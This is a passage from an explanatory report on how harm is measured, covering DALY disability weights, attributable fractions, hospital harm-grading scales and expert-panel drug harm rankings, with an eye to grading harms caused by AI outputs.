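The levels also form an interval scale at best, and the scale does not include death. The researchers therefore needed another question to anchor the levels between 0 and 1. For 30 of the states, one version of the web survey asked respondents to compare two health programmes. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) gives the wording used in its European replication. The first programme prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that causes rapid death. The second prevented 1,500, 2,000,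 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 people from getting an illness that is not fatal but causes lifelong health problems. Respondents said which programme produced the greater overall health benefit. If they split evenly when the second programme helps 5,000 people, one death counts as much as five lifelong cases, so the weight is 1,000/5,000 = 0.2.

Salomon and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the weights from these answers to the levels from the paired comparisons. They put the weights on a logit scale, replacing each weight w with ln(w / (1 − w)), so that every result would fall between 0 and 1 when converted back. They then used the line to calculate weights for all 220 states, including those that no question about programmes had covered.

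The weights for mild conditions are the least reliable that this procedure produces. The largest number offered to respondents is 10,000, so they cannot directly express a weight below 0.1, yet a quarter of the health states in the 2013 set have weights below 0.04. Those weights depend heavily on the shape of the curve that the researchers assumed. They also matter most for a harm that affects millions of people mildly.

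### How far people agree

Salomon and colleagues found that people in different cultures agreed much more in their judgments of illness than critics of earlier weights had expected. Each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results of all the surveys, except for Bangladesh's, which correlated at 0.75. Results from Tanzania, where respondents had the least education on average, correlated at 0.89 with those from the highly educated web sample.

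The European replication surveyed 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Correlations between pairs of countries ranged from 0.855 to 0.944. About 7% of respondents received the same pair of health states twice in one survey, and roughly three quarters of them gave the same answer both times, compared with the half expected from guessing. Averages over thousands of people are stable even though individual answers are fairly unreliable.

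These correlations somewhat overstate the agreement, because the pooled results include the answers from each survey they were compared with. A high correlation also doesn't mean that two populations would arrive at the same numbers. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, surveyed 3,994 Dutch people and found a correlation of 0.94 between the Dutch and European weights. But for 54% of the shared health states, the Dutch weight fell outside the uncertainty interval of the European one.

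Agreement was weaker in Lavender Hill, a poor suburb of Cape Town, where Neethling and colleagues interviewed 677 people using the questionnaire software from the 2010 study. The global weights accounted for only 44% of the variation in the local ones. Residents gave more weight to physical mobility and less to cognition, and they gave an untreated forearm fracture about ten times its global weight. These differences might arise because people there depend on physical work, but some of them are surely noise, since the residents' answers also made moderate vision loss worse than blindness.

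*How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, which draws on 37,318 respondents, has a similar oddity. It gives a moderate acute infection a weight of 0.424 and a severe one a weight of 0.242. Cultural differences don't explain why the milder infection would be rated worse. The most likely cause is a problem in the translated descriptions, which a large sample can't correct.

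### What a description leaves out

Changing a few words in a condition's description can change its weight severalfold. In the 2010 set, a treated spinal cord injury below the neck had a weight of 0.047, less than moderate anaemia. The weight rose to 0.296 in the 2013 study, after researchers added incontinence to the description. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 after they added difficulties in communicating and relating to other people. A thousand people living with the spinal injury for a year would account for 47 DALYs under the first description and 296 under the second.

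Salomon and colleagues present these revisions as corrections, and the rest of the weights were stable. The researchers compared the weights of 185 states common to both rounds and found a correlation of 0.992. It made almost no difference whether respondents imagined the conditions lasting a week or a lifetime, which supports the practice of multiplying a weight by duration. Still, someone had to notice that paralysis had come out as trivial before anyone could correct it, and nobody would have strong enough expectations about an unfamiliar harm to notice a similar error.

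The wording of a description can also raise a condition's severity weight for reasons that have little to do with health. The descriptions of drug dependence in the 2010 study named the drug, despite the usual rule against naming causes, and the weights came out far higher than before. The researchers suspected that the responses partly reflected moral disapproval. A description of anxiety that mentions a fake sexual picture could have the same problem. Leaving the picture out would make the anxiety comparable with anxiety from other causes, but respondents then couldn't take the humiliation into account.

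Liu and colleagues report that the 2017 round of the Global Burden of Disease study still used the 2013 weights. Turner and colleagues, writing in October 2026, trace the modern weights to the 2010 and 2013 surveys and mention no later ones. Some cost-effectiveness studies still use older weights, so two estimates of the same burden can differ simply because their weights come from different rounds. *Estimating the effectiveness of a hospital's interventions in India* lists the changes in weights for patients at one hospital. Between the 1990 and 2010 studies, the weight for poisoning fell from 0.611 to 0.171, while the weight for severe diarrhoea rose from 0.119 to 0.281.

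### Loss of health and loss of welfare

The early weights mixed loss of health with loss of welfare, which covers everything that makes a life go worse. Since 2010, survey respondents have judged only who is healthier. This change is probably one reason the weight for blindness fell from 0.600 to 0.195 and the weight for infertility from 0.18 to 0.01. *The Lancet Global Health Commission on Global Eye Health* notes that the apparent global importance of cataracts fell substantially as a result.

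The word "healthier" may bias the answers. In ordinary speech, a blind athlete can be healthy, while someone with a fever is ill. Respondents who use the word this way will give low weights to permanent disabilities and higher weights to conditions that make people feel sick. Pain, deafness and confusion also don't obviously reduce any single quantity, so different respondents may be comparing different things.

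Salomon and colleagues chose to measure health rather than welfare. Welfare depends on support networks, insurance and personal preferences, so the same paralysis can ruin one person's life and leave another's largely intact. They expected judgments about health to vary less from place to place, and they point out that many legal systems give health a special status. The choice is reasonable for comparing the health of countries. But a low weight for blindness is not evidence that blind people lose little overall, and anyone who uses the weights to compare overall harm will wrongly treat it as if it were.

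For most of the harms that AI outputs cause, the narrower concept leaves out the main loss. The California mother who believed kidnappers had her daughter would be counted as losing about 2.6 hours of healthy life, even if her five hours of fear were classed as severe anxiety (weight 0.523). The $5,400 she lost would not count. A false election claim that caused people to lose their votes would score zero.

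The sexual deepfake would count only through its effects on the victim's health, so a victim who was humiliated but developed no disorder would add nothing to the total. If the victim had moderate anxiety for the 1,000 days in the opening table, the loss would be 0.133 × 1,000/365, or about 0.36 DALYs. The death of someone with 40 years left to live would equal about 110 such cases.

Some alternative measures count a wider range of effects. QALY weights can reflect the effect of illness on daily life. Turner and colleagues also mention the wellbeing-adjusted life year, which relies on people's reports of their own wellbeing. A panel can also weight non-health harms directly, as British experts did for drugs.

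### Whose judgment counts

People who live with a condition know it best, and they often judge its severity differently from people who only imagine it. Turner and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that paraplegia is a severe blow at first but affects people's experience less as they adapt, which outsiders tend to overlook.

Salomon and colleagues warn that people who have adapted to a health loss may underreport it. They add that patients know only their own condition well and so cannot easily compare it with others. They also make a democratic argument for surveying the public, since the weights guide public spending. But if someone with paraplegia has rebuilt a good life and so gives the condition a low severity rating, calling that rating an underestimate assumes that the public's view of paraplegia is correct. That assumption is easier to defend for loss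 of function, which adaptation may leave unchanged, than for loss of wellbeing.

Patients sometimes report more severe losses than the public does. *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort* derived weights from the answers of people admitted to hospital with injuries. For 22 injury categories, these were 1.1 to 22.2 times the 2013 weights. The weight for a hip fracture, for example, was 0.281, compared with 0.058 in the 2013 set. The patients' weights were lower for severe brain injury and for spinal cord injury at the neck. Adaptation could explain the lower weight for spinal injury. Hospital patients probably have worse fractures than average, which would partly explain their higher weights. The short descriptions that the public rates may also make an injury that people expect to heal sound milder than it is.

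The choice of judges would probably matter a great deal for the deepfake. Most people have never had to wonder which of their colleagues has seen a fake sexual picture of them. Victims have, but many of them could not compare that experience with blindness or a broken hip.

### The weak link to death

How the DALY compares illness with death depends entirely on the question about the two programmes, which later researchers have had trouble repeating. People who understand the question should choose the second programme much more often when it helps 10,000 people than when it helps 1,500. In the European surveys, the share choosing it rose by only 12 percentage points among respondents with the least education and 19 points among those with the most. The answers also varied little between mild and severe conditions. Haagsma and colleagues concluded that the question may be unsuitable for web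 surveys of the general public and used the 2010 weights to put their results on the scale.

The question failed in Japan too, so the researchers used the answers from 2010. In Cape Town, Neethling and colleagues tried a different anchor, asking respondents how many years of life they would give up to avoid a condition. The results went in the opposite direction from the paired comparisons, so they too used the 2010 weights. The Dutch researchers scaled their results to the 2013 weights, which depend on the 2010 answers.

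Much of the world's system for weighing illness against death thus comes from one version of a web survey that ended in May 2011. Its organisers recruited respondents largely through scientific journals, meetings and professional networks. Of all the web respondents, 93% had higher education and 44% lived in the United States. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that the household surveys, which did not include the programme question, give no evidence on whether people in different countries make the same trade-off between fatal and non-fatal harm. If a later national study took its anchor from the global weights, the similarity of its weights to the global ones does not independently confirm the trade-off.

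Liu and colleagues did anchor their weights with their own respondents' answers. Their results from 5,750 people in Wuhan correlated at 0.876 with the 2013 weights. This suggests that the question can work, although a correlation would not reveal a shift in all the weights relative to death. A poor anchor does limited damage to comparisons between illnesses because it leaves their order unchanged. It matters most in comparisons between a non-fatal harm and a death.

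Researchers can check whether a person's answers are consistent and whether other people give similar ones, but no outcome could show that the correct weight for severe depression is 0.658 rather than 0.5. DALYs have the form of a ratio scale because their designers chose a zero point and decided how much illness counts as equal to a death, so the meaning of the ratios depends on those choices.

### Years at different ages

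Before 2010, the study also gave less weight to healthy years lost in childhood and old age than to those lost in between, and it discounted future years, so a year lost decades from now counted for less than one lost today. At 3% a year, a common discount rate in global health, a death with 50 years lost counts as about 26 DALYs instead of 50. About 520 people with a condition weighted 0.05 would then match that death, instead of 1,000.

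Anand and Hanson found the implications of both practices unacceptable, and the study dropped them in its 2010 round. Discounting is easier to defend in cost-effectiveness analysis, where it remains common. If analysts discounted future costs but not future health, many programmes would look better the longer a government postponed them. But this argument about when to spend money doesn't justify treating a young person's death as half as bad when measuring harm.

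### From a condition to its cause

A disability weight belongs to a condition such as depression, whatever brought it about. To estimate how much of the burden of depression comes from a particular cause, epidemiologists use the population attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not have occurred without the exposure. In its simplest form:

PAF = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)]

Here p is the proportion of the population exposed, and RR, the relative risk, is the exposed people's risk of the condition divided by what their risk would be without the exposure.

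The Global Burden of Disease study treats bullying victimisation as a risk factor for depression and anxiety. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 teenagers are bullied. Depression affects 80 of the 800 who are not bullied (10%) and 30 of the 200 who are (15%), so the relative risk is 1.5. Without bullying, there would have been 100 cases instead of 110, so the attributable fraction is 10/110, or about 9%. The formula gives the same result: 0.2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.09. If depression caused 30 DALYs in total among these teenagers, bullying would account for about 2.7 of them.

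The calculation is correct only if bullying causes the extra cases. Teenagers who are already depressed may be easier targets, and poverty or trouble at home may lead to both bullying and depression. Epidemiologists try to adjust for such factors, but in this calculation they count any remaining association as causal. The fractions of cases attributed to overlapping causes can also add up to more than 100%. A teenager whose classmates circulate a fake sexual picture is a victim of both bullying and image abuse, and removing either might have prevented the same case of depression.

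An estimate for chatbot use would need the same two numbers, and a lawsuit over one death, such as Bowen Wan's, provides neither. Researchers would first have to define the exposure, since asking a chatbot for a recipe carries a different risk from asking it how to stop taking an epilepsy drug. They would then have to find out how many people use chatbots in the relevant way, and follow users and comparable non-users long enough to count new cases of illness, hospital admissions and deaths. The comparison would be difficult because people who are lonely or ill may turn to chatbots more often. Some users may also benefit, in which case the relative risk could be below 1 and the attributable fraction negative.

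Suppose half the population uses chatbots in a way that raises the risk of depression by 4%. The attributable fraction would be about 2%. Image abuse that affected only 1% of people but tripled their risk would give the same 2%. The effect of the image abuse would be much easier to detect, because a small difference in who chooses to use chatbots could produce a spurious 4% increase, while few confounding factors are strong enough to triple a risk.

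Finding the victims is still the main difficulty in studying image abuse, and those who have suffered most may be the most likely to answer a survey. Researchers would also have to separate AI-generated pictures from real ones shared without consent, then compare victims' later rates of depression, anxiety and suicide with those of similar people. The 2021 Global Burden of Disease study lists bullying, childhood sexual abuse and violence by a partner as risk factors, but not image abuse or chatbot use.

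## How hospitals grade harm to patients

Unlike public health agencies, hospitals grade the harm from individual events, such as a wrong dose or a fall, so their staff have to decide how bad the patient's outcome was and whether the event caused it. Anyone grading an AI incident has to answer the same two questions, usually with less information than a hospital has.

### Nine categories and five grades

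In 1996 the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP) decided that health care needed a standard way to categorise medication errors. Its current index (NCC MERP, 2022) has nine categories. Category A covers circumstances that could cause an error, B to D cover errors that did no harm, E to H cover errors that harmed the patient, and category I covers errors that may have contributed to a death.

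The World Health Organization and the English health service use five grades: none, low (or mild), moderate, severe and death. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* defines them largely by how much care the patient needs and how long recovery takes. Low harm requires no more than extra observation or minor treatment and does not affect the patient's independence. Moderate harm might add less than two weeks in hospital or limit independence for less than six months. Severe harm includes permanent harm, longer hospital stays, a shorter life expectancy and any need for immediate life-saving treatment.

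Suppose a doctor means to prescribe 5 mg of morphine but writes 50 mg. The first row below describes a hazard that exists before the mistake, and the other rows describe its possible outcomes.

| What happens | US index | English physical grade |
|---|---|---|
| The prescribing software lists 5 mg and 50 mg next to each other | A | Not graded, as no patient is involved |
| A pharmacist spots the error before anyone gives the drug | B | None |
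| The patient receives the dose and has no ill effects | C | None |
| Nurses monitor the patient's breathing, which stays normal | D | None |
| The patient vomits and needs one dose of another drug | E | Low |
| The patient spends three extra days in hospital and recovers | F | Moderate |
| The patient has permanent brain damage | G | Severe |
| The patient stops breathing, and staff resuscitate them with no lasting effects | H | Severe |
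| The patient dies | I | Fatal |

The letters don't form a single scale of severity. The first four record how far an error got, while the rest record what it did to the patient. Because H comes after G, reading the letters as a ranking means rating a patient in H who recovered fully as more severely harmed than a patient in G with permanent brain damage. The English scale avoids this problem by giving both patients the same grade, but that hides a large difference between them.

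Both scales grade harm largely by the treatment the patient needs. This makes grading easier, but it leaves a gap in the American index, NCC MERP. The index counts pain as harm, but a patient who is in pain for a day and needs no treatment fits none of its harm categories, because each requires an intervention, a hospital stay, permanent harm or death.

### How far raters agree

Raters agree much better on written scenarios than on real patients. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), 101 users of MEDMARX, an American system for reporting medication errors, sorted 27 scenarios into the index's categories with a kappa of 0.61. Giving some participants a paper or computer algorithm to guide them made no difference. Kappa rose to 0.74 when the researchers merged the nine categories into six, combining C with D, and E with F and H.

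*Reliability of the assessment of preventable adverse drug events* (2008) tested the same index on 30 possible errors involving real hospital patients. Five pharmacists and five physicians graded them, and kappa was only 0.25 for severity and 0.36 for the simpler question of whether preventable harm had occurred at all. After the pharmacists had discussed the cases and agreed on a grade for each, and the physicians had done the same, kappa between the two sets of grades was still only 0.30. Much of the gap between the studies probably arises because the writer of a scenario can state what happened and why, while clinicians working from a patient's records have to infer it.

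Rewording a harm scale may change which grades people confuse without improving agreement. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) describes two surveys in which safety managers from about a hundred organisations graded nine scenarios using the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's harm scale. Kappa was 0.51 for one version of the scale and 0.47 for the next. Managers had difficulty telling temporary harm from an injury that only required additional treatment in the first version, and moderate harm from mild or severe harm in the second. In both surveys, fewer than 60% of the managers chose the same grade for three of the scenarios.

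Temporary and permanent harm are hard to distinguish partly because staff often have to predict how long the harm will last. The median delay between an incident and its entry in the English system is 0 days, according to NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026). But harm counts as severe if it is likely to limit the patient's independence for six months or more, which nobody can observe on the first day. A patient who breaks a hip in a hospital fall will probably never walk as well as before, so the usual grade is severe. Some patients recover after a long stay, which makes the harm moderate, and others die. Staff can correct the grade later.

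Physicians also disagree about whether a bad outcome resulted from medical care or from the patient's underlying illness. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, had 30 physicians review 319 bad outcomes among patients who had left hospital. The physicians had all received the same training, but individual physicians attributed between 7% and 68% of cases to care. The median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26. They were unanimous in seven cases, all of which they attributed to the illness. Neither their experience nor their attitude to patient safety explained the differences.

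Using a statistical model, Forster and colleagues estimated that a hospital would need at least three reviewers, all blaming the care, to be 95% sure that the care had caused an outcome. But the model infers the truth from patterns of agreement among reviewers, so it cannot detect a mistake that most of them share.

Agreement between reviewers on preventability varies even more from study to study. Six reviewers who assessed 50 drug reactions for *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool* reached a kappa of 0.31, with pairs ranging from 0.12 to 0.75. But in *The epidemiology of adverse drug events and medication errors among psychiatric inpatients*, a Japanese study, kappa was 0.95 for preventability and 0.43 for severity.

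Some of this variation may come from what reviewers think the hospital or clinic could have done. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) judged each harm by two standards. Of 233 harms among high-risk prisoners, 151 were probably avoidable by the standards of care outside prison, but only 81 were probably avoidable given the restrictions of prison life.

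That study is another example of the kappa paradox. The general practitioners who reviewed the records agreed 92.9% of the time on whether avoidable harm had occurred, but kappa was 0.12. They disagreed on about 245 of 3,447 cases, and nearly all the cases they agreed on must have been ones where neither saw harm. When the research team checked 335 cases, it agreed with the practitioners on 69%. The practitioners often reported harm where the team saw only poor care that had not hurt anyone.

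### Luck and hindsight

The grade for an error such as the morphine overdose depends partly on luck. McFadzean and colleagues describe a prisoner with a history of impulsive overdoses who received painkillers to keep in the cell. Nobody reviewed the prescription for several months, and the prisoner stockpiled hundreds of tablets. The prisoner then took an unknown number and left hospital the same day after tests and fluids. The researchers graded the harm as mild, but the same lapse in care could easily have been fatal.

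NHS England tells staff to grade only the actual impact on the patient and not to speculate about "potential harm". This is reasonable for a record of what happened to patients, but a hospital that uses the grades to decide which errors to prevent will neglect dangerous ones that happened to turn out well. NHS England asks about future danger separately, and only when an incident has involved no patient. Staff then say whether there is an imminent risk of severe harm or death, and NHS England treats their answers as subjective and speculative.

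Researchers have used the American index to grade both potential and actual harm, sometimes without saying which. The distinction also matters for AI outputs, because clinicians who grade a chatbot's answer this way usually have no patient whose outcome they can check.

Knowing that a patient was harmed can also distort reviewers' judgments of the care, because the danger may seem more obvious than it was at the time. In *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014), reviewers at a Swedish hospital judged 71% of harms preventable. They gave 56% of all the harms the lowest rating that counted as preventable, meaning that prevention was more likely than not but a close call. If hindsight had raised each of those ratings by one step, the true figure would be 15%. The reviewers always knew the outcome, so there is no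 way to tell from their ratings whether it influenced them.

### Reasons to choose a lower grade

In England, moderate or worse harm triggers the duty of candour, a legal duty to tell patients what went wrong and apologise. This can mean work and embarrassment for the staff who grade the harm, so those unsure whether it was low or moderate have a reason to choose low. NHS England's clinical reviewers may raise concerns about data quality but do not change the grades. Published counts do not show how often staff grade too low, because they do not distinguish grades chosen for convenience from honest ones.

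NHS England has removed one threshold that could have had a similar effect. Under its *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, hospitals no longer class some events separately as "Serious Incidents" and are instead supposed to respond to each incident proportionately. The duty of candour still depends on how the harm is graded, though.

A new reporting system can also change the grades a great deal. England replaced its national system with the Learn from Patient Safety Events service between 2021 and 2024. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026) compares average monthly reports from before most hospitals switched with those from after all of them had switched.

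| Physical harm | Old system, per month | New system, per month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +30% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +87% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128% |

NHS England thinks it unlikely that patients really suffered so much more harm. Its other possible explanations include staff being unfamiliar with the new system, staff giving minor incidents less priority, and a change in the mix of organisations. Hospitals also used to check grades before uploading them to the old system, whereas reports now arrive immediately. Those checks could have corrected mistakes or made incidents look milder than they were, and the figures are consistent with either. NHS England had also clarified the definitions, particularly the boundaries between low, moderate and severe harm.

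### Psychological harm

NCC MERP's definition of harm includes emotional and psychological impairment, but its categories suit physical injuries better. An error can leave a patient frightened of hospitals for years without requiring an intervention or a longer stay. The old English system had the same problem because it combined physical and psychological harm in one grade. McFadzean and colleagues gave short-term emotional distress its own category, which they used for 12 of their 247 cases. In one case, a prisoner felt very upset after staff failed to provide promised help with anxiety and sleep before a court appearance.

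After feedback from staff, patients and families, NHS England separated physical harm from psychological harm, and staff now grade both for every patient involved in an incident. If a patient wakes during an operation, heals normally and then needs a year of therapy, the physical harm may be none, but the psychological harm is severe. Moderate or worse harm on either scale triggers the duty of candour, so the duty now applies to this patient even though the wound has healed. The psychological scale has no fatal grade, and staff don't need a formal diagnosis to choose a grade.

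The new grades are worded like the physical ones. Psychological harm is severe if the patient is likely to need treatment or have trouble with normal activities for more than six months, or to develop a mental illness that will take more than six months to recover from. Distress is graded low, however intense, if it needs little or no treatment, passes within a few days and causes no illness. On this scale, a deepfake victim who has nightmares and avoids colleagues for a year could get a severe grade, while one who feels deeply humiliated but carries on as usual could get only a low grade.

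Separate grades are useful only if staff can apply them consistently, and NHS England doubts that they can. It calls the psychological grades experimental and has "low confidence" in them. These grades were still missing from its statistics for January to March 2026, almost five years after the new service began.

### Why reports are not rates

Staff graded the physical harm in 739,846 incidents in those three months, rating 94.2% as no harm or low harm, 3,611 as severe and 4,126 as fatal. Fatal incidents probably outnumbered severe ones partly because staff should choose "fatal" whenever a patient has died and the incident *may* have contributed, so the grade covers many deaths with other possible causes. NHS England's *Learn from patient safety events service data principles* (2021) therefore warns against saying that these incidents caused deaths unless an investigation supports it.

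The counts also don't show how many people each incident harmed. The published statistics use the worst physical grade in each incident, so an error that severely harms eight patients counts once, the same as an error that severely harms one. If an incident affects more than ten patients, staff need to grade only the worst harm and can describe the rest in words. The counts therefore cannot measure the total burden of harm, however much worse severe harm is judged to be than moderate harm.

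The 2021 principles also rule out using incident reports to determine how many incidents occurred, whether a hospital is safe, whether it follows safety guidelines or whether a particular safety programme worked. Reporting is largely voluntary, and the number of reports depends on what staff notice, what they consider worth reporting and how safe they feel reporting it. A hospital that encourages staff to admit mistakes can therefore look more dangerous than one that punishes mistakes.

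Dividing the number of reports by the amount of care provided does not solve this problem, because the number of reports is still a poor measure of the number of incidents. In early 2026, English acute hospital trusts recorded between 9 and 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days. NHS England warns that a low rate may reflect under-reporting and a high rate may reflect a more open culture.

Chart review finds harm without relying on staff to report it. Reviewers take a random sample of patients' records and look for harm in each, so they know how many patients and hospital days their findings cover. The Global Trigger Tool, developed by the US-based Institute for Healthcare Improvement, makes this faster. Nurses first search each record for triggers, clues such as a blood transfusion or an abnormal test result. A physician then helps decide whether the patient was harmed and how badly. The tool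 grades severity using categories E to I of the medication-error index, which it applies to harms of every kind.

Rutberg and colleagues compared this method with voluntary reporting at their Swedish hospital. From 2009 to 2012, reviewers examined 20 random records a month, 960 in all, spending up to 20 minutes on the first stage for each. They found 271 harms, or 33.2 per 1,000 days in hospital, and about one patient in five (197) suffered at least one. Most of the harms were temporary (categories E and F), but eight contributed to a death. The researchers then searched the hospital's voluntary reporting system for the same events and found only 17 of them (6.3%).

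Reports to the voluntary system mostly missed the harms that the chart reviewers found. Over the same four years, the system received 24,834 reports for 128,100 comparable admissions, or about 19 per 100 admissions, while chart review found about 28 harms per 100. Comparing only these rates could give the impression that staff had reported about two thirds of the harms, but the reports also included near misses and other incidents.

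Other hospitals have similar gaps. *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* puts the share of harm that voluntary reporting captures at 2% to 8%. Because the share varies, analysts can't just scale up the reports by a fixed factor. If a hospital's share rose from 4% to 8%, its reported harm would double even if the number of injuries stayed the same.

Chart review misses harm that nobody wrote down, and the Global Trigger Tool counts only physical injuries. Reviewers still have to judge whether care contributed to an injury, although they agree on this better than Forster's physicians did. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a systematic review in which the average kappa for the method was 0.65. Estimates of the share of hospital patients harmed by their care still range from 3% to 40%, so rates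 from different teams of reviewers are hard to compare. Trends are more reliable when the same people review the charts throughout, as they did in the Swedish study, which found no decline in harm despite several safety programmes.

Voluntary reports remain useful for finding hazards and near misses, which the Global Trigger Tool does not count. AI incident databases also depend on what people notice and choose to report.

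## How a panel combined the unlike harms of drugs in one score

NHS England keeps physical and psychological harm on separate scales. In 2010 a group of British scientists gave each of 20 drugs a single score by adding together harms that differ much more, including death, dependence, crime, family breakdown and economic cost. A common scale for AI outputs would also need to add unlike harms together.

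### The panel and its criteria

The scientists used multi-criteria decision analysis, a method for comparing options that differ in several ways. A group chooses the criteria, scores every option on each one, assigns each criterion a weight, and adds up the weighted scores.

The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), which advises British ministers on drug law, developed 16 criteria for drugs in 2009. ACMD's *Consideration of the use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (2010) describes the model as illustrative and still needing validation. In late 2009 the Home Secretary dismissed the council's chair, David Nutt, over his views on how harmful drugs are and on the lack of evidence behind drug policy, according to Medical Xpress's *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011).

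Nutt then founded the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs. Its members and two invited specialists applied the 16 criteria in a one-day workshop. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010), published in the Lancet, reports the results. It doesn't give the panel's size, but *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT* (Näslund, Ott and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 15, citing Wikipedia. An earlier panel of Nutt's had scored drugs in 2007, but *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* explains that weighting the criteria was new.

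Nine criteria concern harm to users and seven concern harm to others. Death and physical damage each appear twice under harm to users. "Drug-specific" mortality means death from the dose itself, while "drug-related" mortality includes lung cancer, road accidents and suicide.

### Swing weighting

On each criterion, the panel gave 100 to the most harmful drug and scored the others relative to it, with 0 for no harm. A drug with a score of 50 is supposed to be half as harmful as the worst one, so ACMD considers this a ratio scale. For most criteria, though, the ratios depend on the panel's sense of what "half as harmful" means. The exception is drug-specific mortality, which ACMD tied to a measurement. A drug scores 100 if a lethal dose is three times the usual dose, and 50 if it is ten times. ACMD still had to make a value judgment about how much worse the smaller safety margin is.

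A score of 100 for crime need not be as bad as a score of 100 for mortality. ACMD compares the problem to adding temperatures in Fahrenheit and Celsius, since a rise from 0 to 100 is much larger in Celsius. Swing weighting is meant to convert the scores to a common unit. Panel members compare how much they care about the swing from no harm to the most harmful drug on each criterion. They first compare criteria within small groups, such as physical harm to users, and give the most important swing in each group a weight of 100. They then compare the top criteria from different groups, and finally the top criterion for harm to users with the top one for harm to others. The last step is to rescale the weights to add up to 1.

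Here is an invented example with two drugs and three criteria.

| Criterion | Drug A | Drug B | Swing weight | Rescaled weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose deaths | 100 | 20 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Family harm | 20 | 100 | 60 | 0.3 |
| Crime | 50 | 100 | 40 | 0.2 |

Drug A's total is 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 66. Drug B's is 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 60, so A is more harmful. If the panel then decides that family harm matters as much as overdose deaths and raises its swing weight from 60 to 100, the rescaled weights become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.17, and the totals become 58 for A and 67 for B. B now ranks as more harmful, although neither drug's scores on the individual harms have changed. The two drugs tie when the swing weight for family harm is 75.

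The weights also depend on which drugs are on the list. Suppose the panel starts with the original weights and adds a drug that is twice as deadly as A but causes no family harm or crime. The new drug scores 100 for overdose deaths, so A falls to 50 and B to 10. The swing on that criterion is twice as large as before, so its weight should double to 200. A then scores 44 and B 40, so their order stays the same. If the panel forgets to change the weight, A scores 41 and B 55, which reverses their order. The same mistake is possible on an AI scale whenever someone adds a much worse kind of output.

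### What the British panel found

Alcohol scored 72, heroin 55 and crack cocaine 54. Alcohol came first because of its harm to others, which contributed 46 points, compared with 21 for heroin and 17 for crack. Crack (37), heroin (34) and methamphetamine (32) scored highest for harm to users, while alcohol scored 26.

Harm to users had 46% of the total weight. These part scores imply that its share would have to rise to about 69% before crack overtook alcohol, so a small change in the weights wouldn't move alcohol from first place. A small change could reverse the order of heroin and crack, because they are only a point apart and crack is worse for users.

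A European panel repeated the exercise with the same 20 drugs and 16 criteria. *European rating of drug harms* (van Amsterdam, Nutt and colleagues, 2015) gives both sets of weights as percentages of the total.

| Criterion | Harm to | British weight | European weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-specific mortality | Users | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Drug-related mortality | Users | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Drug-specific physical damage | Users | 4.1 | 5.6 |
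| Drug-related physical damage | Users | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Dependence | Users | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Drug-specific mental impairment | Users | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Drug-related mental impairment | Users | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Loss of job, home, income or liberty | Users | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Loss of relationships | Users | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Injury | Others | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| Crime | Others | 10.2 | 2.9 |
| Local environmental damage | Others | 3.8 | 1.2 |
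| Family adversities | Others | 8.9 | 11.6 |
| International damage | Others | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Economic cost | Others | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| Damage to communities | Others | 3.2 | 4.1 |

The European panel reached almost the same totals: 72 for alcohol, 55 for heroin and 50 for crack. In its sensitivity tests, alcohol ranked fourth, behind heroin, crack and methamphetamine, when the weight on harm to others was below 10%. The paper reports that alcohol stays first even if any single criterion receives all the weight. That can't be right, because alcohol scored 40 for the loss of jobs, homes and other tangible things, and the rules require some drug to score 100 on that criterion.

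These tests also vary only the weights. If the panel scored alcohol too high, alcohol could wrongly come first under nearly any weighting.

### How independent the later panels were

Panels in Australia, New Zealand and the United States have since used versions of the same method. Bonomo, Norman and colleagues (2019) report the Australian results in *The Australian drug harms ranking study*, and Broman, Davis and colleagues (2026) report the American results in *US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms*. The New Zealand figures below come from Näslund and colleagues.

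| Panel | Experts | Drugs | Criteria | Most harmful drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2010 | 15 | 20 | 16 | Alcohol 72, heroin 55, crack 54 |
| Europe, 2015 | 40 | 20 | 16 | Alcohol 72, heroin 55, crack 50 |
| Australia, 2019 | 25 | 22 | 16 | Alcohol 77, crystal methamphetamine 66, heroin 58 |
| New Zealand, 2023 | 23 | 23 | 17 | Alcohol, methamphetamine, synthetic cannabinoids |
| United States, 2026 | 17 | 19 | 18 | Fentanyl 90, methamphetamine 84, crack 83 |

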